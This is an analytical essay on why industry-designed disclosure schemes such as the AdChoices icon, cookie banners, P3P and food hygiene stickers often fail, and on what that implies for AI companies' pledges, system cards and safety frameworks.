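# Why industry-run voluntary disclosure schemes fail, and what that implies for AI companies' commitments

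## What a disclosure scheme must do to work

In a voluntary disclosure scheme, companies agree, without a legal duty, to publish information about their products or conduct in a form that they or their trade body designed. Examples include the scheme behind the small icon in the corner of targeted advertisements, many corporate sustainability reports, and the promises of openness that leading AI companies made in 2023. Industries often offer such schemes when legislators are considering regulation.

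Disclosure schemes fail in two ways. People may ignore the information because they do not notice it, cannot understand it or have no way of acting on it. Or companies may game the scheme by complying in form while withholding or distorting what matters. Judging where a given scheme is likely to fail requires an explanation of how publishing a fact could change a company's behaviour.

### Three arrangements that share a name

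The word "disclosure" covers three different arrangements. Under a voluntary scheme, the company decides whether to publish, and it or its trade body decides how. Under a legally required notice designed by industry, such as the cookie banner on European websites, the law makes the company tell people something but lets it choose the wording, layout and buttons. Under a fully mandated disclosure, government decides the content, the format and often the place. Since 1998, for example, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post in their window the letter grade, A to C, from their latest hygiene inspection.

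Businesses' freedom to design their own notices can undermine a disclosure scheme. The OECD (2022), in *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness*, warned that businesses may aim at technical compliance with a disclosure rule and neglect whether the notice informs anyone, particularly if they expect the information to drive customers away.

Evidence about one of the three arrangements does not always apply to the others. A cookie banner can show how companies use the freedom to design a disclosure, but very little about how they use the freedom to stay silent, because the law requires them to disclose. The success of a mandated disclosure is likewise weak evidence that a voluntary one will work. Evidence of failure probably generalizes better. If people cannot follow a notice that a government designed for their benefit, a company with reasons to be vague is unlikely to write a much clearer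 one.

Food hygiene ratings in the UK provide something close to a controlled comparison of mandatory and voluntary display. In 2010 the Food Standards Agency, the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, launched a scheme that rates restaurants, cafés and food shops from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good") after an inspection by the local authority. Wales has required businesses to display their rating since 2013 and Northern Ireland since 2016, while England only encourages it. When the agency sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 premises in late 2025, the shoppers saw a rating sticker at 95% of premises in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England.

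Encouragement did raise display in England from its 2017 level of 55%. But England is an unusually favourable case for a voluntary scheme, because public inspectors set the rating and the agency designed the sticker. Businesses decide only whether to display it.

### The disclosure chain

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen of them American, to find out why some changed behaviour and others did not. It described an "action cycle" that can be split into five steps: a company publishes information, people notice it, they understand it, they act on it by changing what they buy, where they work or whom they lobby, and the company changes its conduct in response. With hygiene stickers in England, the chain already breaks at the first step for three in ten businesses, which don't display one.

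In the Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2 FHRS Wave 10*, a survey of 4,804 adults over the winter of 2024–25, 91% recognised the sticker, although only 44% had checked any business's rating in the previous twelve months. Placement probably explains much of this. Fung and colleagues pointed out that people put limited time into everyday decisions and settle for choices that are good enough, so information has to reach them when and where they choose, in a form that suits their habits. Diners can see a grade on the restaurant door at a glance, whereas only the few who plan ahead will see the same grade in a public database.

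Readers must also be able to understand what is disclosed. Anyone who went to school can read a letter grade. American employers must provide data sheets on the hazardous chemicals in their workplaces, but in one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. A single grade is simpler but leaves out detail, and whoever writes the formula decides for the reader how much dirt is acceptable.

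People must also be able to act on what they learn. A grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, and a worker who learns that a solvent is dangerous may find it hard to change jobs or persuade the manager to change solvents. Diners in most British towns can eat elsewhere, and 82% of respondents to the Food Standards Agency's survey said they would not eat at a place with a rating of 2. They may behave differently in practice.

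As for the last link, 82% of English businesses with a rating of 4 or below told the Food Standards Agency that they were making changes to improve it. This figure should also be discounted, because 86% of English businesses in the same telephone survey said they displayed their sticker, while mystery shoppers found that 70% did. Early research on the Los Angeles grades provides stronger evidence. It found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, which owners are likely to notice.

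A disclosure scheme can also change people's behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read the nutrition table on packaged biscuits. If the shoppers still choose by price and taste, the policy has no effect. If they switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, or choose healthier biscuits but eat far more of them, the policy has an effect but fails to reduce heart disease, which was its purpose. A scheme succeeds only if the change in behaviour serves its purpose. This test also applies to schemes whose sponsors cite the number of documents published or the number of people who clicked.

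### Why silence should unravel

A disclosure scheme has no effect until companies publish, and a company with bad news has a reason not to. Economists have argued that staying silent doesn't help such a company, because people who understand its motive will take silence as a sign of bad news.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each firm knows its own quality, and buyers pay each firm an amount equal to the quality they believe it has. If no firm discloses its quality, buyers assume the average, 50. Every firm above 50 would be paid more if it disclosed, so all of them do. Buyers now know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50 and average 25. Firms between 25 and 50 therefore disclose too, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5, and so on. In general, if the firms below some level *t* stay silent, each is paid *t*/2, so a firm just under *t* gains by disclosing.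 This holds for every *t* above zero, so firms keep disclosing until only the very worst, which has nothing to gain, is left.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that the result holds even without competition. In its example, a single seller has a box that may hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller states that the box holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal any data about a product but may not misreport it. If the buyer has "extreme skepticism" and treats any missing data as very bad news, the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

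This is the best theoretical case for leaving disclosure to industry. If the argument holds, a law against lying is enough, and a law compelling companies to publish adds nothing. But the argument holds only under conditions that Grossman and Milgrom set out.

Buyers must be able to verify the claims, as anyone can by counting apples or weighing a diamond. Grossman contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no third party could check because there is no settled meaning of "best". Where quality is too costly to verify, he argued, a seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will then be suspicious of anything less than a full warranty.

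Disclosure must also cost firms little. Suppose that publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points of quality. A firm at 20 then nets 10 by publishing, which is the quality buyers would assume it had if it kept quiet along with every firm below 20. It has nothing to gain by publishing, so the unravelling stops there. If publishing cost 50 points, no firm would publish.

Buyers need to know that the seller has the information. They can assume the apple seller has counted his apples. But a company that reports no test result may never have run the test, and outsiders who can't tell whether it did have weaker grounds for assuming that it is hiding a bad result.

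Finally, buyers must distrust firms that stay silent. Suppose half of them naively assume a silent firm is average, the other half reason correctly, and the price settles midway between the two beliefs. Every firm below about 33, the worst third, is then better off saying nothing, because the naive buyers raise the price it gets.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people distrust silence. In their game, a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average, so they seem to have withheld information deliberately rather than out of confusion. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless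 they received repeated feedback. A laboratory game is very different from a market, but the problem is probably worse in markets, because people seldom learn what a disclosure omitted; diners who fall ill, for example, can rarely tell which meal was responsible.

British diners seem to be divided in much the same way. Of those who had heard of the hygiene scheme, 58% told the Food Standards Agency they would be less likely to eat at a business with no sticker at the entrance, and 49% said they would worry that the business was hiding a poor rating. So about half of them reason like Grossman's buyers, at least when asked in a survey.

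That has not been enough to make the worst kitchens disclose their ratings. The Food Standards Agency also audited 413 English premises with ratings from 0 to 2. Only 71 displayed a sticker, and just one of those stickers was valid. Most of the others appeared to date from an earlier inspection. Conditions for unravelling were close to ideal: the inspection had already taken place, a sticker costs next to nothing, and anyone can look up the true rating on the agency's website. Almost all the low-rated businesses still failed to display their current rating, presumably because few customers stop at the door to check.

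### The AI instruments and the checks

AI companies have relied on three instruments, all of which began as voluntary disclosure. They mostly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

In a public pledge, one or more companies promise to behave in a certain way or to publish certain things. In July 2023 President Biden announced pledges by seven leading AI companies, which included being more open about security testing, risk management and the capabilities and limits of their systems. A pledge itself discloses little, so its value depends on what the companies publish afterwards.

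A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report that a company publishes with a model. It describes the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran on it and the safeguards the company added. Of the three instruments, it is the most like a nutrition table or a hygiene rating, except that the company usually inspects its own model.

In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards are inadequate. Because this commitment concerns future conduct, readers can verify it only by watching what the company does when the commitment requires it to stop.

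In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Mary Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, responded to the 2023 pledges by warning against impatience. She recalled that the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 at first provided no standardised reporting and left out railroads and banks. Corporate accounts became useful over decades, as investors pressed for more, accountants and rating agencies gained a stake in the system, and successive crises led Congress to tighten it. The precedent supports patience with a weak start, but it involved a legal duty and organised users. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve, and that those which grew stronger had strong groups representing users and benefited at least some of the disclosing companies. Whether AI disclosures improve may therefore depend on who reads them and whether those readers have any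 leverage.

Seven checks follow from the chain and the conditions for unravelling. They apply to an icon or a food label as well as to a safety framework.

1. Do people see the information and understand it? If they do not, nothing further along the chain can happen.
2. When someone acts on it, does the choice take effect? An opt-out that the company's systems fail to honour gives people only the feeling of having chosen.
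3. Who sets the pass mark? A company that writes its own formula can pick one under which its products do well.
4. What does the company leave out? Selective disclosure, the practice of publishing favourable facts and omitting unfavourable ones, pays for as long as readers fail to treat the gaps as bad news.
5. Who joins, and what sanctions await members who fall short? Without sanctions a company can free-ride, enjoying the good name or the regulatory relief that the scheme brings while others bear the costs.
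6. Who outside the scheme can penalise a false statement or a broken promise? Grossman and Milgrom ruled out lying by assumption. In practice a regulator, a court or a customer with a contract has to make lying expensive.
7. Who audits the claims, and who appoints and pays the auditor? The hygiene inspector works for the local authority. A restaurant that could hire its own inspector, and replace one who was too strict, would have a much less informative sticker.

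## Is the notice seen and understood? The AdChoices icon

Since October 2010, American advertisers have marked many of the online ads they target at individuals with a small triangle containing the letter "i", often next to the word "AdChoices". Researchers have studied whether people see the icon, what they think it means and how many use it, so the icon is a good case for the first check.

### How the scheme works

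A news site usually loads content from advertising networks, which are firms that place ads on many sites. Each network can store a cookie, a small text file, in the visitor's browser. If the visitor later visits an online shoe shop or a health site that uses the same network, the network reads its cookie, adds the visit to a profile and picks ads to match. The industry calls this behavioural or interest-based advertising.

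The icon is a link meant to lead to an explanation of the practice and to a page where people can opt out of targeting by one participating company or by all of them. The page records the choice in another cookie, which the companies' servers are supposed to read as an instruction not to target that browser. People have to opt out again if they switch to another browser, and may have to if they clear their cookies. The opt-out covers only targeting, so companies may still collect data about someone who has opted out, for purposes such as reporting on how ads perform.

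*AdChoices?* (Komanduri, Shay and colleagues, 2011) traces the scheme to two rounds of pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. In 1999 a group of ad companies announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) and proposed principles to the FTC. The FTC praised the principles but still asked Congress for a law, because voluntary rules could not bind the tenth of the industry outside the NAI, or members that left. Congress never passed one. When the FTC returned to the subject in 2009, the NAI and other trade groups formed the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which published its own principles that July and launched the icon programme the following year. One of those groups, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, listed "fend off adverse legislation and regulation" as one of its core objectives.

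### Noticing

Unlike a consent pop-up, the icon does not interrupt anyone. *Tracking the Trackers*, a 2011 Stanford study by Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer, measured it at about 13 by 13 pixels. The smallest standard display ad is 88 by 31.

Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,503 Americans in 2012. According to MediaPost's *20% Of Web Users Notice Behavioral-Advertising Icons*, 20% said they had noticed the icon, 24% said they had not and 55% did not know. By then, companies were displaying it about a trillion times a month. The Interactive Advertising Bureau's general counsel replied that any brand marketer would envy 20% awareness after little more than a year. That may be a good result for a brand, but most of the people who had not noticed the icon probably had no other way of learning that they could opt out.

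The market research firm Parks Associates found even lower awareness, although its figures conflict. *Consumers Unaware of Opt Out Settings with Online Ads* reports that 6% of US households with broadband had seen the icon in 2013, compared with 5% in 2011. But the firm's earlier account of its 2011 survey, *Are Online Users Aware of OBA practices and the Choices Available*, reports that 19% had seen an icon and 5% had clicked on one. The later report's 5% may therefore be the share who had clicked, which makes its comparison poor evidence of a trend, but awareness was low in both accounts.

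Awareness of the icon seems to have stayed low for years. In studies from November 2019 to February 2020, reported in *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles*, Habib, Zou and colleagues (2021) asked 280 Americans about the icon, and 40 (14%) recalled having seen it. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers tend to be younger and better educated than the population, so the public at large would probably have been no more likely to recall it.

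### Understanding

The most informative experiment on what the notice conveys is Leon, Cranshaw and colleagues' *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?* (2012). They analysed responses from 1,505 people recruited for an "Internet usage survey", a title that didn't reveal their interest in privacy notices. Participants first came across ads with an icon and a tagline during an online task. Afterwards, half remembered the ads, but only 12% correctly remembered the tagline.

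The researchers then showed participants the notice again and asked what it was for. Of those who saw the word "AdChoices", 45% thought it was there to sell advertising space, and 27% thought it offered a way to stop tailored ads. Across all the versions, most participants expected clicking the notice to make more ads pop up.

The phrases "Why did I get this ad?" and "Configure ad preferences" both outperformed "AdChoices", according to *Privacy Tool User Studies* (Cranor, 2012), a briefing on this and related research at Carnegie Mellon University. The industry had some warning of this from the 2009 *Online Behavioral Advertising "Icon" Study*, in which the Future of Privacy Forum, an advocacy group with industry funding, tested symbols and short phrases on an internet panel. As Hernandez and colleagues point out, "AdChoice" did worse in that study than several alternatives.

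Better wording would not have solved the problem. Even with the best tagline, according to Cranor, most people did not realise that the icon led to a choice, and they were afraid to click it. Her team had interviewed 48 Pittsburgh residents without technical backgrounds in the summer of 2011. Some did not realise that the icon was clickable, and none knew that it led to an opt-out page. Familiarity with the web did not seem to help much in later years either. Of the 280 people whom Habib and colleagues questioned, 152 expected the icon to give more information about something, and six expected choices about targeted ads.

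People also misjudged what opting out would do. In Leon and colleagues' experiment, 63% believed it would stop companies from tracking them online, according to MediaPost. Most networks promised only to stop showing targeted ads. Someone could therefore notice the icon, complete the opt-out and still be tracked without knowing it.

### Clicking and opting out

Better Advertising, a company the DAA had approved to supply the icon, published some of the earliest figures on its use. Over six months, the company had displayed almost 10 billion ads with the icon. According to ClickZ's *Few Opt Out of Behavioral Ads*, people clicked on the icon once for every 28,500 times it appeared, and about 5% of those who clicked opted out, which works out to one opt-out for every 570,000 appearances. The company's chief executive compared the icon to a nutrition label and took the low opt-out rate as a sign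 that transparency reassures people.

A later study, *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020), measured the share of ads shown to users who had opted out by any route. It used transaction records from an ad exchange, a marketplace where advertisers bid for space on web pages. In the United States, these users saw 0.23% of the ads. That is far higher than the click figures might suggest, partly because a person who opts out once is counted again with every ad they see afterwards. It is still tiny for a scheme backed by the largest companies in the industry.

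Low use may not mean the notice has failed, since there is some evidence that people do not mind targeted ads. In Parks Associates' 2011 survey, over a third of those who had clicked said they did not opt out because they wanted ads suited to their preferences, and almost another third said they did not care enough about the ads they saw. Google told the FTC in 2010 that for every visitor to its own settings page who opted out, about four edited their interests and ten did nothing.

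However, all these people had already found the settings. Most people never found them, and the experiments suggest that many of them mistook the icon for an invitation to buy advertising and so did not know they had a choice. The exchange data alone cannot distinguish people who were content from those who were unaware, but the comprehension studies make it hard to interpret the 99.77% figure as consent.

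The industry might be comfortable with an obscure notice because opt-outs reduce revenue. In the same records, ads shown to opted-out users brought in 52% less than comparable ads shown to everyone else. The exchange and publishers, the websites that carry the ads, bore the loss. If more people had understood the icon and used it to opt out, many of the businesses displaying it would have lost revenue.

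### What companies displayed, and what opting out did

People often could not see the icon because companies did not display it. In March 2011, Komanduri and colleagues visited the 100 most popular websites in the United States and opened four pages on each. They excluded ads that matched the page's content, such as drug ads on a medical site. That left 164 pages with other ads and with trackers belonging to NAI members. Industry estimates implied that about 80% of the ads were behavioural, so most of these pages should have carried a notice, but only 35% did.

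When the researchers repeated the exercise that summer, the figure had risen to 50%. Many sites had improved around 29 August, the deadline the Interactive Advertising Bureau had set for its members, which evidently prompted companies to act. But the gain was mostly in links at the very bottom of the page. The rules allowed these, but people were least likely to see them because they may have to scroll a long way to find them. The number of pages with such a link rose from 12 to 46, while the share of pages with a notice beside at least one ad rose only from 27% to 35%.

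Hernandez and colleagues found a much lower figure in August 2011. On the home pages of the 500 most popular US sites, they found 627 ads from outside networks, and 62 of them (9.9%) had the icon. They counted individual ads instead of pages and did not try to exclude ads that needed no notice, so this is not a compliance rate. Even so, industry representatives had said both that the vast majority of such ads were behavioural and that the biggest companies had adopted the icon. With icons on a tenth of the ads, at least one of those claims had to be wrong.

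The opt-out was unreliable. In August 2011 the NAI's page failed to register opt-outs from ten companies when Komanduri and colleagues used Internet Explorer, and neither the NAI's tool nor the DAA's worked in Safari on its default settings. Opt-outs also did not cover companies that joined later, and the NAI grew from 34 members to 74 between January 2010 and August 2011. Four members admitted in their privacy policies that some earlier opt-outs might no longer work.

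In July 2011, the Stanford group tested whether 64 NAI members stopped tracking users who opted out, by opting out and checking the companies' cookies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, counted 33 that left their tracking cookies in place. Most of these companies broke no rule, because NAI members had promised only to stop targeting ads, not to stop tracking. But at least eight had promised to remove the cookies and did not, according to Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt Out*, a law firm's summary of the test. The FTC can take action against a company that breaks such a promise.

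In MediaPost's *Ad Networks Continue Tracking Users Who Opt Out*, NAI director Charles Curran defended the continued collection, saying networks often needed the data for operational purposes such as limiting how many times a person sees the same ad. Yet ten networks, including Google, did remove their tracking cookies, so an ad business could evidently run without them. What opting out meant also varied by company. By summer 2011, 35 of the NAI's 74 members told users that opting out would end tracking or data collection, while 27 promised only an end to targeted ads.

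*Self-regulation for Online Behavioral Advertising (OBA)* (An, Kang and Jin, 2018) analysed participating companies' websites in 2013 and again in 2015, and found that their notices had improved slightly but still fell short of the standards set by the DAA and the FTC. The scheme is still active. In *Privacy Watchdog Ensures Audiomob Adheres to Digital Advertising Privacy Best Practices* (BBB National Programs, 2026), the body that polices the DAA's principles describes how it got a London ad platform to correct its notices.

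The icon also means different things in different places. AdExchanger's *Heading Back Into The Trenches Of Notice And Choice* describes a trade reporter who clicked on it in a banner ad on CNN's website and tried 47 times to get rid of an ad for a video game. The DAA explained that the tool behind the icon belonged to Google and was not part of the industry-wide controls. Its chief executive said that "scores" of publishers and networks use the icon as a gateway, and it may lead to a privacy policy, a company's own settings or the DAA's opt-out page. Someone who learns what the icon does on one site may therefore find that it does something else on the next.

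Browser makers tried to remove the need to find an icon. With Do Not Track, a person could set a preference once and the browser would send it to every site. *Explaining DNT* (Rijo, 2026) says it collapsed because sites were free to ignore the signal. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, is legally binding in five states.

### Why the industry's survey looks so different

The industry's own evidence, by contrast, suggests that most American adults recognise and understand the icon. The Digital Advertising Alliance's *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026) polled 1,003 American adults through SurveyMonkey over two days in February 2026. Of these, 85% said they recognised the icon, 67% said they had clicked on it at least once and 58% picked the correct description of what it does. Recognition was up from 79% in 2024, according to PPC Land's *85% of Americans now recognize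 the AdChoices icon, DAA survey finds*.

Some of the gap with the earlier research may be real, since people have had more years to see the icon and a sample of the general public differs from a group of Mechanical Turk workers. But if the whole gap were real, recognition would have risen from 14% to 79% in about four years, for an icon that had already been in use for almost ten. How the DAA asked its questions probably explains much of the difference.

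To measure recognition, the Digital Advertising Alliance asked people whether they knew "the AdChoices icon with the blue triangle" from advertising, websites or apps. The wording gave respondents the icon's name and appearance, and people can easily feel they have seen a blue triangle somewhere. Respondents could answer "a great deal", "somewhat" or not at all, but could not say they were unsure, as more than half of Turow's respondents did. The survey also did not ask about an invented icon, which would have shown how many people claim to recognise something that does not exist.

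To test understanding, the DAA asked people to choose among three possible meanings of the icon. The correct one, that it "gives you information and choices about the types of ads you receive", could be guessed from the name AdChoices. The other two, that it helps people buy ads and that it replaces the current ad with a new one, drew 21% each. If everyone who did not know the answer picked at random, another 21% guessed correctly and only about 37% knew it. Even those 37% may not have known what the icon was for, because the correct option did not mention tracking or opting out.

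In a later question, after reading an explanation of what happens when someone clicks on the icon, 85% of respondents said the icon was very or somewhat easy to understand. Only 58% had picked the right meaning, so at least 27% of the whole sample must have called the icon easy to understand after getting its meaning wrong.

The DAA's 67% figure for clicks is harder to dismiss, because even with a tiny click rate, many people may have clicked at some time. If the trillion icons a month of 2012 had all gone to some 250 million Americans, the average person would have seen about 4,000 a month and, at Better Advertising's rate, clicked roughly once every seven months. Many of those clicks may have been accidents, and a few people may have made most of them, but the 67% could still be right. It is poor evidence, though, that people use the icon to control anything. The best available measure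 of that is still the 0.23% of ads that went to people who had opted out.

The DAA's chief executive, Lou Mastria, said of the 2026 results that the best way to understand consumers' preferences is "simply to ask people what they like and want". Asking is a reasonable way to learn preferences but a poor way to find out whether a notice works, because people can't reliably report what they overlooked and because a trade body that commissions a survey also chooses the questions. The last question asked whether new advertising laws should make room for independent watchdogs "like those of AdChoices", and 87% said yes, a figure the DAA could usefully cite to legislators.

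### Testing a notice by what people do

Notices can be tested before anyone adopts them. When California gave residents the right to stop companies selling their personal information, Habib and colleagues tested 23 combinations of icon and text. They showed each of 1,468 people one combination on a screenshot of a fictitious shoe shop's website. A blue toggle with the words "Privacy Options" best conveyed that people had a choice. The state attorney general's office then proposed its own version of the toggle. In a further experiment, people were much more likely to mistake the office's version for a working switch than the researchers' version, and the office later recommended the researchers' design instead.

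Even that research mostly measured what people expected to happen. A fuller test would start with people who are busy with something else and do not know that the notice is being studied. Researchers would count how many click it, ask those who want to opt out to do so, count how many succeed, and check whether the company's systems then behave as those people expected. Some participants would see different wording or no notice, so that researchers could measure the notice's effect. Advertising companies routinely compare versions of their ads in a similar way, so they had the means to test their icon. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the DAA never compared the usability of its scheme with that of an alternative such as a browser setting.

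Most readers of an AI company's system card are specialists, but the same kind of test would work on them. Researchers could give the cards for two models, one with weaker safeguards, to people who choose software for a hospital or a bank, then see which model they pick and whether the cards affected their choice. Counting downloads or asking customers whether they value transparency would not show whether the cards affect decisions.

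## Does the choice take effect? Cookie banners

European law requires the cookie banner, unlike the AdChoices icon, but industry designs it. Since a 2009 amendment, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has obliged websites to obtain a visitor's consent before storing cookies that the service does not strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard by requiring consent to be freely given, specific, informed and expressed by a clear affirmative act. The advertising industry wrote the technical standard that carries a visitor's answer to advertisers. The banner therefore shows what happens to a compulsory notice when the companies that stand to lose from a refusal control its design.

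The industry had also influenced the law. As Klonick recounts in *Ban Cookie Banners* (2025), a Dutch parliamentarian proposed in 2000 to ban cookies set without the user's prior, explicit consent. Advertisers lobbied to "save the cookies", and the directive that passed in 2002 required only clear information and a right to refuse. Consent was not required until 2009.

### From a click to a consent signal

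IAB Europe, the online advertising trade body, published its Transparency and Consent Framework in April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) describes how the first version worked.

A website installs a banner from a company that supplies the software, called a consent management platform. Advertising companies join a public list, which had 550 names in October 2019, and declare which of five standard purposes they collect data for. When a visitor clicks, the software writes the answer into a "consent string" and stores it in the visitor's browser. This short code records the purposes the visitor accepted, the companies that may receive data and the platform that collected the answer. Any advertising company with code on the page can request the string from the software, or receive it as part of a web address.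 The company should check that the string includes it and its purposes, and not collect or use the visitor's data if either is missing.

Visitors see only the banner, so they cannot tell whether the software recorded their choice, whether that record reached the advertisers or whether the advertisers obeyed it. Researchers can check from outside whether the software recorded the choice and can trace much of its delivery, but they cannot see what an advertiser does with data on its own servers.

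### How the design decides the answer

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK in September 2019, looking for banners from the five most common platforms. They were able to read the banners on 680 sites, and applied three minimal tests drawn from European law. Users had to consent through an explicit act, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 80 sites (11.8%) passed all three.

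Half the sites had no "reject all" button. Most of those that had one put it on a second page, while "accept all" was always on the first. About a third inferred consent from something other than a deliberate choice, such as scrolling or visiting the site. Sites that named the companies receiving data listed a median of 315, and reading the descriptions of these companies would have taken the average reader about half an hour.

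Banners that steer people in this way are dark patterns, interface designs that push people towards the choice the company prefers. To measure the effect, Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into the websites they visited in everyday life. Each participant saw eight designs several times. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In 93% of cases people never went beyond the first page, so they would not have seen a reject button on the second.

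The sample of forty was small, mostly young and well educated, and many were recruited through a computer science mailing list. But a much larger experiment also found strong effects. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the banner shown to 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019. In one comparison, the banner listed categories of cookies with a box beside each. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started empty and 83.55% when they started ticked.

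Cookiebot, one of the platforms, gave the researchers its logs of about three million decisions on 2,000 websites. Acceptance was 5.6% when the boxes were empty by default and 98.8% when they were ticked by default. The gap was just as wide, although this was not an experiment because the websites had chosen their own settings.

Even the banner's position affected how many visitors interacted with it. In the German experiment, 37% interacted with a box at the bottom left of the screen, compared with 3% for a bar across the top. Yet of the 1,000 banners Utz and colleagues examined on popular European sites, 27% were at the top and almost none were at the bottom left. More than half used colour, hidden settings or pre-ticked boxes to encourage acceptance.

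A high consent rate therefore reflects the banner's design more than users' preferences. Quantcast, one of the largest platforms, announced in 2018 that over 90% of users had consented. Like the low opt-out rate under the AdChoices icon, that figure cannot show that people wanted tracking, because accepting was the easiest click under most banners.

Responsibility for the designs is hard to assign, because the platform supplies a template and the website adjusts it. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, cites a finding that 38% of platforms offered their customers no design free of nudges. Nouwens and colleagues found that popular set-up tools let a website count mere browsing as consent even after the website had asked them to detect European visitors, for whom this was illegal.

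### When the record contradicts the click

Of 94 visitors who told Utz and colleagues what they thought would happen if they clicked "decline", 12 expected the site to carry on as if they had accepted, and 28 expected it to shut them out.

The 12 were right about some sites. Matte and colleagues built a crawler that requested the consent string from each site's software, as an advertiser would. It visited 22,949 European websites in September 2019 and found 1,426 that used IAB Europe's framework. On 141 of them (9.9%), the string recorded consent to at least one purpose before anyone had touched the banner. This broke the framework's own policy, which allowed platforms to generate a consent signal only after a clear affirmative action.

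The researchers also refused consent by hand on 508 sites whose banners allowed refusal. On 27 of these (5.3%), the string still recorded consent to all five purposes. On another 34, it recorded consent to some of them. Matte and colleagues left these 34 out of the 5.3% because companies might claim a legal ground other than consent for certain purposes, so the figure is conservative.

A false record of consent could also spread to other sites, because the framework let websites share answers through a common cookie so that visitors would not have to answer the same question everywhere. On 20 sites, the researchers refused consent but found it recorded in that cookie anyway.

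Still, false records were much rarer than slanted banners. Pre-ticked boxes appeared on 236 of the 508 sites, almost nine times the number that recorded full acceptance after a refusal. Perhaps few companies needed to falsify answers because they could so easily get the ones they wanted. An audit that checked only whether the software recorded clicks accurately would have passed most of these sites.

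### P3P: valid codes and false ones

An earlier standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), was meant to save people from having to read privacy policies. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, released it in 2002. Websites would publish their policies in a form that software could read, and the browser would compare each policy with its user's preferences. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, relied on a short version for cookies, written in three- and four-character codes. By default, it restricted cookies that outside companies could use to track people across websites, unless the codes were acceptable.

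This gave websites a strong reason to send codes that the browser would accept, but nobody checked that the codes were true. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected codes from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. More than 97% of the faulty codes would have got past Internet Explorer's default filter. The researchers could detect only malformed or self-contradictory codes, so they would have missed any that were false but well formed and consistent.

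Some of the errors were innocent, and Microsoft itself caused many. MarTech's *Google*, a trade-press account of the dispute, reports that Microsoft's support pages had recommended an invalid code as a workaround for a browser problem, and that its own sites live.com and msn.com were among the offenders. Other sites were openly dismissive. According to Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013), YouTube and Facebook sent a statement that began "This is not a P3P policy!" The browser did not recognise any of the words as codes, so it let the cookies through.

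Google argued that Microsoft's filter broke newer features, such as Facebook's "Like" button and signing in to other sites with a Google account, according to the Benton Institute's *Google says IE privacy policy is impractical in modern Web*. That is a fair criticism of an ageing standard, but a company that could not describe its cookies in P3P could have sent no code and accepted the restrictions. Google instead sent a message that a person would read as a refusal to take part, but that would still get its cookies past the browser's filter.

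Cranor, who had led the group that wrote P3P, still thought the idea was good but called the standard "practically useless to end users". A common template for AI companies' system cards would have the same weakness if readers or software checked only that each company had filled in every box.

### What regulators and courts changed

Banners improved after regulators began to penalise particular designs. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct banners on 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites where the study detected a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The archives missed many banners, so the percentages are rough, but the trend is clear. Six years after the GDPR took effect, about seven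 in ten of these sites still had no detected reject option, even though the study counted a reject button on any page of the banner.

One of the two largest bursts of improvement in cookie banners came in 2022, after the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google and Meta at the end of 2021 for leaving the reject button off the page where people could accept. Google's fine was €150 million, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023), a study of automated banner checks. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and many French websites added reject buttons over the following months. Neither CNIL's recommendation of January 2020 nor the end of its grace period in March 2021 had produced a comparable jump.

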